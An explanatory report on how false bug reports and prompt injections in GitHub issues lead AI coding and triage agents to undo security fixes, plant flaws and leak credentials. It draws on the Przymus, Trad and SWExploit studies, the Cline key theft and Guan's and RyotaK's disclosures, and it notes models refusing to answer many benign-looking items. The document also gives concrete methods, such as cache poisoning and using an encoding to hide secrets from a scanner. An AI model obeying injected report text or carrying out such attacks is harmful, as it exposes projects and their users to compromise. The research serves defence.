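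None of the automated checks stopped the change. An input filter looks for hostile text, and this was a grumpy but normal complaint. LlamaGuard 4, Meta's model for spotting harmful requests, rated it safe, and GPT-4.1-mini accepted it as suitable for automatic repair. CodeQL flagged nothing, because it searches code for known dangerous patterns and a deleted check leaves it little to find. GitHub's Copilot reviewed the pull request and described the deleted pattern as "now-unused". It hid three further comments because its confidence was low.

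Trying to reproduce the fault wouldn't have helped either. The function does refuse such input, so a system like Cash App's, which drops a report if the fault never appears, would reproduce it on every run. An agent that writes a test for the reported failure, as PostHog's does, would write one that the harmful patch passes.

Almost everything in such a report can be true. An honest user may well have pages with very long tags and could file the same complaint in good faith. The company would need to ask what the check was for, but nothing in the ticket prompts that question.

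### Fifty-one reports against one agent

For the main experiment, Przymus and colleagues had Devstral, a small open model, write 51 false bug reports about five Python projects: Django, Flask, pip, requests and scikit-learn. They developed the attacks on Django, then ran them automatically on all five projects. SWE-agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a patch for every report. It led a public ranking of coding agents when the study began in May 2025. A security researcher and a penetration tester examined the patches and judged that 46 (90.2%) did what the attacker wanted.

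| What the report was meant to achieve | Reports | Attacker succeeded | Best input filter objected | Project's tests failed outright | Copilot raised a security concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Add insecure code to the product | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Add test code that leaks secrets or runs remote commands | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Waste effort on pointless changes | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
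| Get the agent to do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 12 | 30 |

One passage in the study gives eight reports for the unrelated tasks, which would make 54 in all, but the table and the description of the experiment both give five, which fits the total of 51.

Some of the 46 successes were only a nuisance, such as an unrelated task to add a file with the digits of π written out in English. Of the 38 reports that targeted security, 33 (87%) succeeded, so leaving out the nuisance reports barely changes the success rate.

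The projects' own tests worked best against patches that undid security fixes, failing outright in seven of 14 cases, probably because developers often add a test along with a security fix. In three more cases, additional tests failed, but the total stayed within the number of failures that the project tolerates. A company that took every new failure seriously would have caught ten of the 14 patches with its existing tests. But the tests caught none of the ten patches that put harmful code into the tests, where it never reaches the product but does run in continuous integration, which may have access to passwords.

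The best input filter was OpenAI's o4-mini with a short prompt to check the report for anything suspicious, which flagged 24 reports, or 47%. Among the specialized filters, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five, Meta's PromptGuard three and LlamaGuard none. These filters check for attempts to manipulate a model or for plainly harmful requests, so they can miss a report that appears only to complain about long HTML tags.

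Przymus and colleagues also ran the filter on 100 existing issues from the requests project, and it wrongly flagged three. At that rate, if one report in a hundred were hostile, only about one flagged report in seven would be hostile. GPT-4.1-mini with the same prompt flagged 34 of the 100, too many for it to be useful in practice.

The 58% for Copilot is generous because it counts every patch on which Copilot made some comment about security. Only one of those comments was among the high-confidence ones that Copilot shows directly. On 17 patches, Copilot put a warning among the low-confidence comments, which a reviewer has to open. Somebody would then have to believe the comment and reject the patch. CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches.

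The filter and Copilot together flagged 35 of the 51 reports (69%). They flagged nine of the 14 undone fixes, and including outright test failures raised this to 11. That is a decent result for three lightweight checks, though an attacker can send another report after each rejection.

The researchers estimate that a false report cost about $0.0003 to write, the filter about $0.003 to run, and the agent's repair $0.87. At those prices, an attacker could write a thousand reports for 30 cents, and having an agent work on all of them would cost about $870.

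### Harmful extras in a genuine report

An attacker can also start from a real bug and add a harmful requirement. Trad, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, using 150 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real problems in open-source Python projects with tests that show whether a fix works. For every bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote five altered reports. Each kept the original problem but added a requirement that would introduce one of five flaws: running outside commands, loading stored data unsafely, writing files to a location an attacker chooses, hanging on certain input, or using a weak hash to protect sensitive values.

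This produced 750 reports. The researchers kept a report only after it had worked on a trial agent that also ran on Gemini, then gave the same text to an agent running on each of three other models. They counted an attempt as a success only if the patch passed the tests and contained the flaw, connected to code that the program runs.

| Model | Fixed the bug, original report | Fixed the bug, altered report | Added the flaw | Did both |
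|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

On average, the agent fixed the bug but also added the flaw in 51.7% of cases. It added the flaw far more often than that, but many of those patches failed the tests because the original bug was hard to fix. Among the patches that did fix the bug, 74% to 83% contained the flaw.

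The extra requirement did little harm to the repair, and GPT-5-Mini fixed more bugs with the altered reports. Trad and colleagues suggest that the added technical detail helped it. A company therefore can't rely on broken fixes to detect hostile reports.

Some flaws were easier to introduce than others. Weak hashing succeeded in 64% of attempts with MiniMax-M2.5, the highest rate for any model and flaw. It takes only a few lines that look like normal helper code. Writing files to a chosen location had the lowest success rate of any flaw with two of the models (44.7% and 40%), perhaps because file operations are more likely to make tests fail.

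Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, was also vulnerable. When Trad and colleagues gave it the 206 reports that had fooled all three models, it fixed the bug and added the flaw in 85.4% of cases. This rate can't be compared directly with the 51.7%, because these reports were already known to work best. But even if Opus had resisted all the other 544 reports, it would have failed on more than 23% of the full set. The researchers suspect that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. This is plausible, but one model tested on a selected sample is weak evidence for a trend.

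The harm is also less direct than these percentages suggest. The planted code takes its input from environment variables, which are settings on the computer that runs the program. A stranger who files a bug report usually can't change those settings on a company's server, so they would need some other access to exploit the flaw. The researchers ran the patched programs and confirmed that they could trigger the planted code, but they supplied the settings themselves.

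Detection worked poorly. Four language models classified the reports as hostile or harmless before any repair. Their average accuracy was 44.5% with a short prompt and 62.3% with a list of warning signs. After the repair, Semgrep and Bandit, two programs that search code for dangerous patterns, averaged 39.4% accuracy. Language models given the patch and those programs' findings averaged 55.4%. These figures cover both hostile and harmless cases, so they don't measure the share of attacks caught. Among patches that passed the tests and contained the flaw, Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% and Bandit 10% to 13%.

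The judges did better when they saw the report, the patch and the findings together, averaging 65.9%. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%. This probably helps because the suspicious thing is often a mismatch between the request and the code. In one missed case, a report asked for an option to skip some checks, but the patch also computed fingerprints of secret settings and wrote them to disk.

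To see why the judges missed so much, the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort 600 of the misses by the judge's stated reason. In 359 the judge mistook the harmful part for a normal fix or feature, and in 161 it required an explicit statement of bad intent, which no competent attacker would supply.

### Why the success rates differ so much

*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest headline figure of these studies. Its method, SWExploit, also starts from genuine bug reports, the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. A language model alters each report, checks what the agent does with it, and revises the report up to ten times. The planted code stays inactive unless the program receives a particular piece of text, so normal tests never trigger it.

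The researchers tested 12 combinations of three agents and five models from Anthropic and Google. Among the patches that fixed the bug, 71% to 91% contained the flaw. But the 91% comes from an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash that fixed only 11% of the bugs, so about 10% of its attempts both fixed the bug and contained the flaw. Across the 12 combinations, that share of all attempts ranges from about 8% to 39%. The three highest, at 36% to 39%, all used Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in the study at fixing bugs. As agents get better at fixing bugs, more of the patches that contain the flaw will pass the tests.

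Attackers can't always exploit a flaw in the code. Chen, He and colleagues wrote inputs meant to trigger the planted code and succeeded with 13% to 54% of all patches, depending on the combination. They call this a lower bound because other inputs might have worked.

Chen, He and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Przymus and colleagues' method, and it planted a working flaw in at most 7% of patches. Most of the gap between this and the 90% comes from the scoring. They counted a flaw only if other code in the program called it, and the adapted method mostly produced insecure functions that nothing used. They also tested it on a different task, adding a command-running flaw to a benchmark bug report.

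This criticism applies to reports that ask for new insecure code, but not to reports that ask the agent to undo a security fix, because removing a check from a function already in use takes effect at once. The 13 successes out of 14 for that tactic therefore seem more convincing than the overall 90%, though 14 is a small sample.

SWExploit did much worse when Trad and colleagues reran it on 100 tasks with their three models, producing a working fix with a flaw in only 18.8% to 26.4% of attempts. However, they were comparing it with their own method, had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five flaw types, and used fixed text instead of revising it over several rounds against each agent. Detection also depended on the attack method. Given the report, the patch and the scan results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.1% of the time on the SWExploit cases but 75.8% on the newer ones, so a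 detector that does well against published attacks may do much worse against new ones.

### Would a maintainer merge the change?

None of the three studies showed a patch to a maintainer who thought it was real. The closest test was in the study by Przymus and colleagues, where an experienced developer and a security specialist read all 51 reports. The reports looked plausible at first glance. On closer reading, the experts thought people would stop most of them, since a request such as sending a server's settings to an outside address is obviously wrong. Requests to undo fixes or make pointless changes were harder to recognize. However, Vercel's records suggest that many reviewers don't read closely.

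A well-written false report may be more likely than a poorly written one to get its patch merged. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025) examined 3,180 pull requests that Copilot wrote in response to GitHub issues. Maintainers merged 77.1% of those that came from issues with a narrow scope, pointers to the relevant files, a suggested approach and several other good qualities, compared with 45.9% of those from issues that were poor on all of these counts. This is only a correlation, and the projects had chosen to give these issues to Copilot, so they presumably wanted the changes. But an attacker who has read the source code can easily write a false report with the same qualities.

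Some companies let an agent review pull requests. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on pull requests that reversed real security fixes, the same kind of patch that the Django report produced. Each pull request came with one of 15 misleading descriptions. When the description presented the change as a bug fix, the weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 40%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most. The researchers deliberately made the sample hard by keeping only cases that at least one of two small models had approved. They also did not tell the reviewers to look for security problems.

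The strongest models may be better at noticing a harmful change in someone else's work than at refusing to write one. Claude Opus 4.5 added the flaw in most of Trad and colleagues' cases, and its successor caught most of the reversed fixes. This is a guess, because the two tests used different tasks and attacks, but if it is right, it would be a reason to have a separate model review each patch.

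All the coding agents in these experiments ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on the best current models. The projects were also unusually convenient to attack because they were popular Python projects with public code, so an attacker could name the right function in a report and propose a believable change. Someone attacking a closed product would have to describe the fault without seeing the code, and couldn't see the resulting pull request. Przymus and colleagues consider access to the code helpful but not essential.

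The studies tested agents with their normal instructions, so they don't show how much it would help if a company told its agent never to weaken a security check without approval.

### When a triage agent rewrites the report

In these experiments the coding agent read the attacker's own words, but in a feedback pipeline it would often read a ticket that a triage agent had written from one or more public posts. Nobody seems to have tested a false report in such a pipeline from start to finish.

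Someone has attempted a simple version of this attack at least once. Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord, files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and its owner has a coding agent implement them. In September 2026, one of these issues asked for a new command that would also secretly award the requester a million points. Nakibly and Babo (2026) report the case in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*. They found it while searching GitHub for text that agents can read but people can't see. The request also told the agent not to mention the award during review, so it is partly a prompt injection. The search covered only hidden text, so it doesn't measure how many false reports are written in visible text.

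The closest experiment to triage is a small one by Chen, He and colleagues, who had the altered reports rephrased before the coding agent read them. Rephrasing alone barely reduced the share of patches containing the flaw, from 77% to 75% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 79% to 77% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result may not apply to triage agents, because they usually shorten and combine reports, while rephrasing keeps all the content.

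Shortening feedback should make attacks that depend on technical detail less effective, because a triage agent that reduces a complaint to what the user wants might well drop a request for a particular piece of extra code. Most app store reviews are too short to include such a request anyway. Support tickets and GitHub issues have more room, and a triage agent may keep the detail on purpose. In PostHog's June case, the scout passed on the complaining agent's suggested fix word for word.

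A false report needs much less detail to get a security fix undone. A complaint that long pages have stopped working since the last update could be enough, because the coding agent can find the responsible change by itself. Przymus and colleagues found that even a vague request to undo recent changes produced a patch that undid them. The complaint would also pass an investigation step like PostHog's, because checking the code would show that it is true.

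Combining reports could also help the attacker. In the SWExploit study, the altered reports scored above 0.93 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is identical. A pipeline that merges similar reports would probably group an altered report with genuine ones about the same bug. The resulting ticket would include a requirement that only the attacker had submitted, alongside real errors reported by real users.

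Rewriting feedback as a ticket also changes who appears to be making the request, because the ticket carries the name of the company's own agent and the pull request cites the ticket. Melo and colleagues found that descriptions citing an earlier approval or discussion were among the most effective at getting harmful changes past AI reviewers. GLM-5 did worst on these, though it was otherwise one of the better reviewers and rejected over 80% of the same changes when they came with other descriptions. The approvals in that test were invented, so a reviewer who looked for them would have found nothing, whereas a reviewer in a feedback pipeline would find a real ticket.

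## Can text in a report take control of the agent that reads it?

Yes, it can. In 2026, researchers showed that text in GitHub issues and pull requests could make agents built by Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak the passwords they worked with. In February, someone published a tampered version of the coding tool Cline, and they most likely got its publishing key through an attack that began with the title of an issue. Most of the models in one recent test resisted such attempts. They also seem to be rare on GitHub, but the only large count of them covers hidden text and not text a person could see.

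### Why an agent can mistake a report for an order

A triage agent on GitHub usually starts automatically when somebody opens an issue. A script combines the company's instructions with the issue's title and text, and the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Nakibly and Babo explain that the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from material to work on. The company can put markers around the issue's text and add a warning not to obey it, but the markers and the warning are also text, and training only makes the model likely to respect them.

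Nakibly and Babo had to take these precautions themselves when they used language models to search GitHub for prompt injections. They wrapped each suspicious passage in markers, removed any forged markers from it, and told the models never to follow the text inside them.

Honest bug reports are full of instructions. A user may list the commands that reproduce a crash, and the agent might need to run them. An agent that ignored every request in a report couldn't do its job. Two of the attacks described below exploited this by disguising the attacker's instruction as a technical problem that the agent had to fix before it could continue.

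An injected instruction, unlike a false bug report, can have nothing to do with the product, so the damage depends on what the agent can access. The security researcher Aonan Guan makes this argument in a write-up that ThreatCluster reposted as *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Guan points out that these agents' job is to read text from strangers, and that they need passwords to do it. He compares the attack to phishing, which still succeeds because employees have to open messages from outside.

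A person watching the queue may not notice an attack, because GitHub doesn't display text inside HTML comments. An agent that receives the raw text of an issue reads those comments along with everything else. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking report that Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, crashed on certain API keys. A hidden comment in the report contained instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy a GitHub access token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

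### How an issue title could reach Cline's publishing keys

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to respond first to new GitHub issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how the new agent's settings let anyone with a GitHub account start it by opening an issue. The agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web, and the issue's title went directly into its prompt.

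The agent seemed to have access to little worth stealing. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), it could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. The only valuable credential directly within its reach was the API key billed for its use of Claude. Cline kept its publishing keys in a separate job, which released a test version every night.

But the two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then put altered files in their place. The nightly job would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing keys. GitHub had made this easier a month earlier, when it began deleting old entries as soon as a project's cache passed 10 gigabytes, instead of once a day.

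The keys for Cline's test version could also publish the normal one. Stores for editor extensions tie a key to a publisher, and npm, the JavaScript package registry, ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and package for both versions. A stranger's issue could therefore lead to a release for every Cline user without anyone at the company merging a code change.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up with two emails and a message to Cline's chief executive, but got only a ticket number in a reply that looked automated, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. When Cline checked npm's management page, it saw no active keys because the page didn't list the exposed one.

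The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials. He passed it on, and Cline replied that it had revoked every key.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that the user hadn't asked for. The tampered version stayed available for about eight hours. StepSecurity, a security company, estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026). Some of those downloads probably came from automated jobs, so fewer people may have been using the affected version. A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, considered the impact low, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

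Cline had told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval. That requirement didn't help here, because anyone with the key could publish to npm directly.

### What the intruder is known to have done

Khan tested only the first step. He opened issues in a copy of Cline's repository, and the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, executed his code in every attempt. He had used the cache technique in earlier work on other projects, but for Cline he only described how it would work.

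Cline's account has a similar gap. It explains what an attacker could have done with the triage agent, then reports that a third party used the npm key. The Hacker News went further and wrote that events had followed Khan's scenario exactly, but the evidence it gives is the use of the key.

| Step | Khan's work | The intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes the triage agent run a stranger's code | Demonstrated in a copy of the project | Someone tried it on the real project |
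| Altered files reach the nightly release job | Described only | Job failures between 31 January and 3 February fit this |
| The attacker takes the publishing keys | Described only | Someone had a working npm key, but how they got it is an inference |
| The attacker publishes a tampered version | Described only | Confirmed on 17 February |

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) presents the evidence for the attempt on the real project, a deleted issue he found in a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called glthub-actions, with an "l" in place of the first "i", opened the issue on 28 January with a title copied from Khan's tests. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Khan had run his tests in a public repository, so anyone following his activity could have seen them.

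The same account opened and closed more test issues until 31 January, the day the odd failures in the nightly job began. Khan recognised the failures as a trace his own open-source cache-tampering tool can leave. He couldn't tell whether the triage agent was the way in, but he considered it the most obvious path.

Bargury is highly confident that the owner of this account stole the key and published the tampered version. He thinks the owner was a bug hunter making a point, because the payload was harmless and the account had also probed a test repository where the software company New Relic invited such attempts. The timing makes it reasonable to infer that the owner stole the key. The evidence that the owner also published the tampered version is weaker, because almost three weeks passed between the issue and the release, and the thief could have given the key to someone else.

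Khan's article probably didn't cause the theft. Cline removed the agent within half an hour of the article, so anyone who took the key by this route almost certainly did so before then. Because Cline responded slowly, they had 39 days after the first report to take it, and they could learn the method from Khan's public tests.

### Similar flaws in other agents

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's GitHub integration, which Cline had used. By default, the integration was supposed to let only people with write access to a repository start the agent, but its check also let through every GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anybody can register. Such an app can open issues on any public project, so RyotaK could start the agent as an outsider. His issue led the agent to read the secrets in its own process and write them into the issue, where he could see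 them. He could then use those secrets to obtain a token that allowed changes to the code.

Anthropic used a similar setup in the integration's own repository. An attacker could have altered the integration there, and every project that used it would have received the change. RyotaK reported this on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

RyotaK also found a risky setting in an example that Anthropic had published for others to copy. Like Cline's setup, it let any user start the triage agent. Anthropic's documentation warned about the setting but suggested that it could suit agents that only label issues. RyotaK worked out how even such an agent could lead to a takeover. An attacker could steal its token, which allowed edits to issues, and wait for a trusted colleague to ask a second, more powerful agent for help. The attacker could then edit the colleague's issue before the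 second agent read it, giving that agent orders under a trusted name.

A feedback pipeline has the same arrangement when a weak triage agent writes tickets that a stronger coding agent reads. Even if the company carefully limits the triage agent's tools, its tickets could still carry an attacker's words to the coding agent, which has more access.

Anthropic closed this route by making the agent ignore issues and comments edited after it starts. It rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid $4,800 in all. The repairs took several rounds between February and April because RyotaK kept finding ways around them. By June, he had reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system. Microsoft (2026) found another gap in the same integration. Anthropic had hidden the secrets from commands the agent ran, but the agent's tool for reading files could still read them.

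Guan's disclosure, published in April, covered agents from three companies. He worked on two of them with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In each case, the agent read an instruction on GitHub and posted the stolen passwords there, so the attacker didn't need a server.

| Agent | Where the order was | Bounty | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | $100 | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and blocked one command |
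| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | $1,337 | Added warnings to the agent's instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden comment in an issue | $500 | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it |

The Copilot attack is the most informative because GitHub had added three defences outside the model. It removed passwords from the environment in which the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for possible passwords, and blocked connections to most outside sites. Guan got past all of them. The passwords were still in the memory of related processes, a simple encoding hid them from the scanner, and the agent sent them out in a pull request, which it had to be allowed to open. The attack still required a maintainer to unwittingly assign the issue to Copilot.

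SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's view that the fixes by Anthropic and Google left the main problem unsolved because both agents kept more tools than they needed. He hadn't tried to break Anthropic's fix, so his view is a judgment about the design. Anthropic didn't dispute the general point and told him that the reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

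### How many people try this on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo have made the only large count on GitHub, examining 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. About two thirds came from a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests opened by people and agents from June to September 2026. The rest came from a partial archive of GitHub activity going back to August 2025.

The researchers looked for HTML comments, which an agent reads but a person doesn't see. After they removed routine markers left by software, 4.9 million items still had hidden text. They used two language models to narrow these down to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI. In 60% of those, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own template, a form that GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request. The researchers read the remaining 5,251 items themselves and confirmed 2,281.

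| Purpose of the hidden text | Items |
|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 |
| Steering what an AI writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 |

Attacks were therefore about 2% of the confirmed cases, or one in 3.3 million items. This average is misleading because the attackers were selective. At the average rate, a project that receives 100 issues and comments a day would be attacked about once every 90 years, but Gemini CLI was attacked four times between March and August 2026. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were on projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

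Twenty-four of the attacks were aimed at an agent that the project ran, 17 of them at a triage agent. Eleven of the others came from a single account, which posted the same request in its own repositories to get visiting agents to star and follow it. Excluding those eleven, three quarters of the attacks were aimed at a project's own agent. Nine attacks named the target's actual tools or output fields, so their writers must have studied how the project had set up the agent.

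The most common goal was to steal passwords (19 attacks). Sixteen attacks, including the eleven requests for stars, tried to get the agent to do something else for the attacker. The remaining eight tried to forge the agent's decision, the goal most relevant to a feedback pipeline. In one, a normal-looking report to a Microsoft project contained a fake internal note telling the triage agent that somebody had already reviewed the issue and that it should pass. An attacker who wanted a particular complaint to become a ticket could plant a similar note.

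Among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time, and only two were less than a month old. A rule that filters out new accounts would have caught almost none of these attacks. Some of the attackers may have been researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo counted these as attacks anyway, because such a service can receive a real password.

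Attacks didn't become more common over the four months with complete data. There were 15 in June, including the 11 requests for stars, then five, eight and four in the next three months. The share of new issues and pull requests containing hidden text of any kind more than doubled, mostly because more projects used it to coordinate their own agents. Ten projects used hidden markers to record things like an approval or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment can type the same marker. A copied marker might fool an agent that doesn't check who wrote it, but Nakibly and Babo didn't test this. They found no attack that copied a project's real markers.

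Attacks tend to stay online after they are posted. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still up with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read that text.

### Would these attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 items to five models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted, with short instructions and four fake tools that recorded its attempted actions without carrying them out. Four of the models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never followed a hidden order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, did so in eight cases (19%).

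The overall rate understates the risk for triage. Luna failed in 7 of the 17 attacks on triage agents (41%) and in only one of the other attacks. It applied the attacker's labels or decision in four of the eight forgery attempts. Luna is a realistic choice for triage because companies often use small, fast models for agents that run on every new issue.

When the researchers removed the HTML comments and repeated the tests, no model did what the attackers wanted. They note that a company that strips all such comments will also lose the hidden instructions its staff rely on.

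The four perfect scores don't prove safety. Even if the 43 attacks were independent tests, a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Opening an issue is free, so an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The researchers recorded only one response per item, so the test covers only the first step of an attack and may miss an agent that goes wrong later.

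Models seem to have become harder to manipulate. Opus 4.5 obeyed Khan's title every time in January, while Opus 5.5 obeyed none of the 43 attacks in November. The comparison is loose because Khan wrote his title for that agent and could adjust it until it worked, whereas the 43 attacks were fixed and some were crude.

Resistance also had a drawback, because Opus 5.5 gave no answer at all to 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet 5.5 gave none to 16. A few of these refusals persisted without the hidden text, but most didn't. In a pipeline, a refusal would leave the report untriaged. If the agent read many reports in one batch, a single hostile one might stop it from handling the rest, which would be an easy way to delay a real complaint, though nobody seems to have tested this.

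The search suggests that these attacks are hard to filter automatically. After the template check, the stronger of the two classifying models had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and the researchers agreed with 32 of those labels, or 3%. It had put the other 11 real attacks in the category for steering what an AI writes. Its precision was low mostly because attacks are so rare. The model wrongly labelled 987 items as attacks, which is only about one in 5,000 of the items with hidden text, but fewer than one in 100,000 was a confirmed attack.

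Searching for suspicious phrases worked even worse. In one month of GitHub data, 116 of the 123 candidates it left were false alarms. Many came from people reporting or discussing prompt injection, so a filter that deleted them would have removed some genuine security reports.

### Orders in plain sight, and outside GitHub

The count of 43 attacks is a minimum because it excludes orders that a person can see. Khan's test, the issue on the real Cline project and Guan's attack on Anthropic's reviewer all used a visible title. None of them would have been counted, and removing hidden comments wouldn't have stopped them. The true number could be much higher, because an attacker has little reason to hide an order from people if an agent will act on it within minutes and the attacker can then rename the issue, as happened at Cline.

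There seems to be no similar count for app store reviews, posts on X or support tickets, and no confirmed case of an agent following instructions in one. Guan expects the same pattern in agents that read Slack messages, email or the task tracker Jira, but he tested only agents on GitHub.

Earlier counts of injections in other settings vary widely. According to Nakibly and Babo, Khodayari and colleagues found about 13 per million web pages, while Zhang and colleagues found hidden ones in about 1% of résumés. Job applicants have a personal stake in the result and may expect a machine to read what they send. Most people who review an app have neither reason to attempt an injection, but a competitor or fraudster who knew that an agent read the reviews would have both.

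An attacker would probably have to work differently in those channels. Web pages and GitHub's text format hide HTML comments when displayed, but a review or a post may show them. Some Unicode characters are invisible almost anywhere, and a sequence of them can encode a message. Nakibly and Babo found invisible characters in 1,777 of the two million project description files they checked, but nearly all had an innocent purpose and only one hid an instruction to a visiting agent. A visible instruction would be simpler if the company lets an agent read the queue before any person does.

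The immediate damage would usually be smaller than at Cline. An agent that only summarises app reviews can't run commands or access publishing keys, so the worst it could do directly is write a misleading summary or ticket. The greater danger is that it copies the attacker's instruction into a ticket that is then read by a coding agent with more access.

In the closest known example, a player asked for a secret million points, and the Discord bot Kings_Herald turned the request into a GitHub issue for its owner's coding agent. The player also suggested disguising the beneficiary's name so that a reviewer wouldn't recognise it in the code. The request didn't exploit any technical flaw and would work only if the coding agent treated everything in it as part of the specification.

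Nakibly and Babo don't report whether the owner's agent built the command. None of their five models acted on the order, but the test ended after the first response, which a coding agent would normally use to look at the existing code. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's members and bots write. That rule could fail here, because the project's bot filed the issue containing the player's words.

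## Which checks hold up before a complaint becomes a ticket?

Reproducing a fault is the best check against invented bugs, and counting only complaints from paying customers makes it more expensive to submit fake ones in bulk. Neither check stops a true complaint that leads to a harmful fix. Error logs are weaker evidence than they seem, because outsiders can often write to them. None of these checks does much against prompt injection, since an agent has usually read the text by the time it runs the check.

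### What it costs to be counted

If a pipeline counts accounts instead of posts, 20 complaints from the same account count as one. But new accounts are cheap. Many platforms verify new users by sending a code to a phone number, but fake verifications are sold on an open market. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks their daily price in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The average was 10 cents for X, 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*. Verifying 20 accounts on X would therefore cost about $2. If a filter caught 90% of them, an attacker would need 200 accounts to get 20 through, which would cost about $20 to verify.

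Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". Those costs exclude what an attacker spends to disguise devices and internet addresses. Stricter identity rules seem to raise the price. The University of Cambridge reports that verification is expensive in Japan and Australia because of SIM card costs and photo ID rules, while in the US and UK it is almost as cheap as in Russia.

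Requiring a minimum account age delays an attacker only once. Someone can register 20 accounts now and use them next year, or buy old ones, so the requirement mostly stops people who only recently decided to attack.

Asking for money works better. Suppose a pipeline opens a ticket only after *k* paying customers make the same complaint, and the cheapest purchase that qualifies costs *p*. An attacker who buys every account then has to spend at least

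*k* × *p*.

With a threshold of 20 customers and a $20 subscription, an attacker has to spend at least $400. If a filter also catches 90% of the fakes, the attacker needs 200 subscriptions on average, or $4,000. But the minimum applies only if each account costs the attacker $20. The table shows cheaper ways to reach the threshold, with an assumed price for stolen accounts.

| How the attacker gets 20 "paying" accounts | Cost |
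|---|---|
| Buys 20 subscriptions at $20 | $400 |
| Buys 4 subscriptions that each allow 5 logins | $80 |
| Buys 20 stolen accounts at $2 | $40 |
| Buys 20 subscriptions and gets refunds | $0 |

A company can close some of these gaps by counting payers instead of logins, and by waiting until the refund period ends before counting them. Stolen accounts are harder to exclude because their owners did pay.

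The attacker can also reuse accounts. If the same twenty subscriptions support ten requests in a month, each request costs only $40. If the company limited each account to two requests a month, the attacker would need 100 accounts for the same ten requests, and each request would cost $200. A cap on each account's influence therefore helps most when accounts are expensive.

Caps and weights can backfire, though. Suppose a company weights each customer by the square root of what they spend, so that big customers don't drown out small ones. One account that spends $100 has a weight of 10, but ten accounts that spend $10 each have a combined weight of about 32. Any rule that gives each extra dollar less weight than the last rewards an attacker for splitting the money among fake accounts. Weighting in direct proportion to spending removes that reward but lets the biggest spenders outvote everyone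 else.

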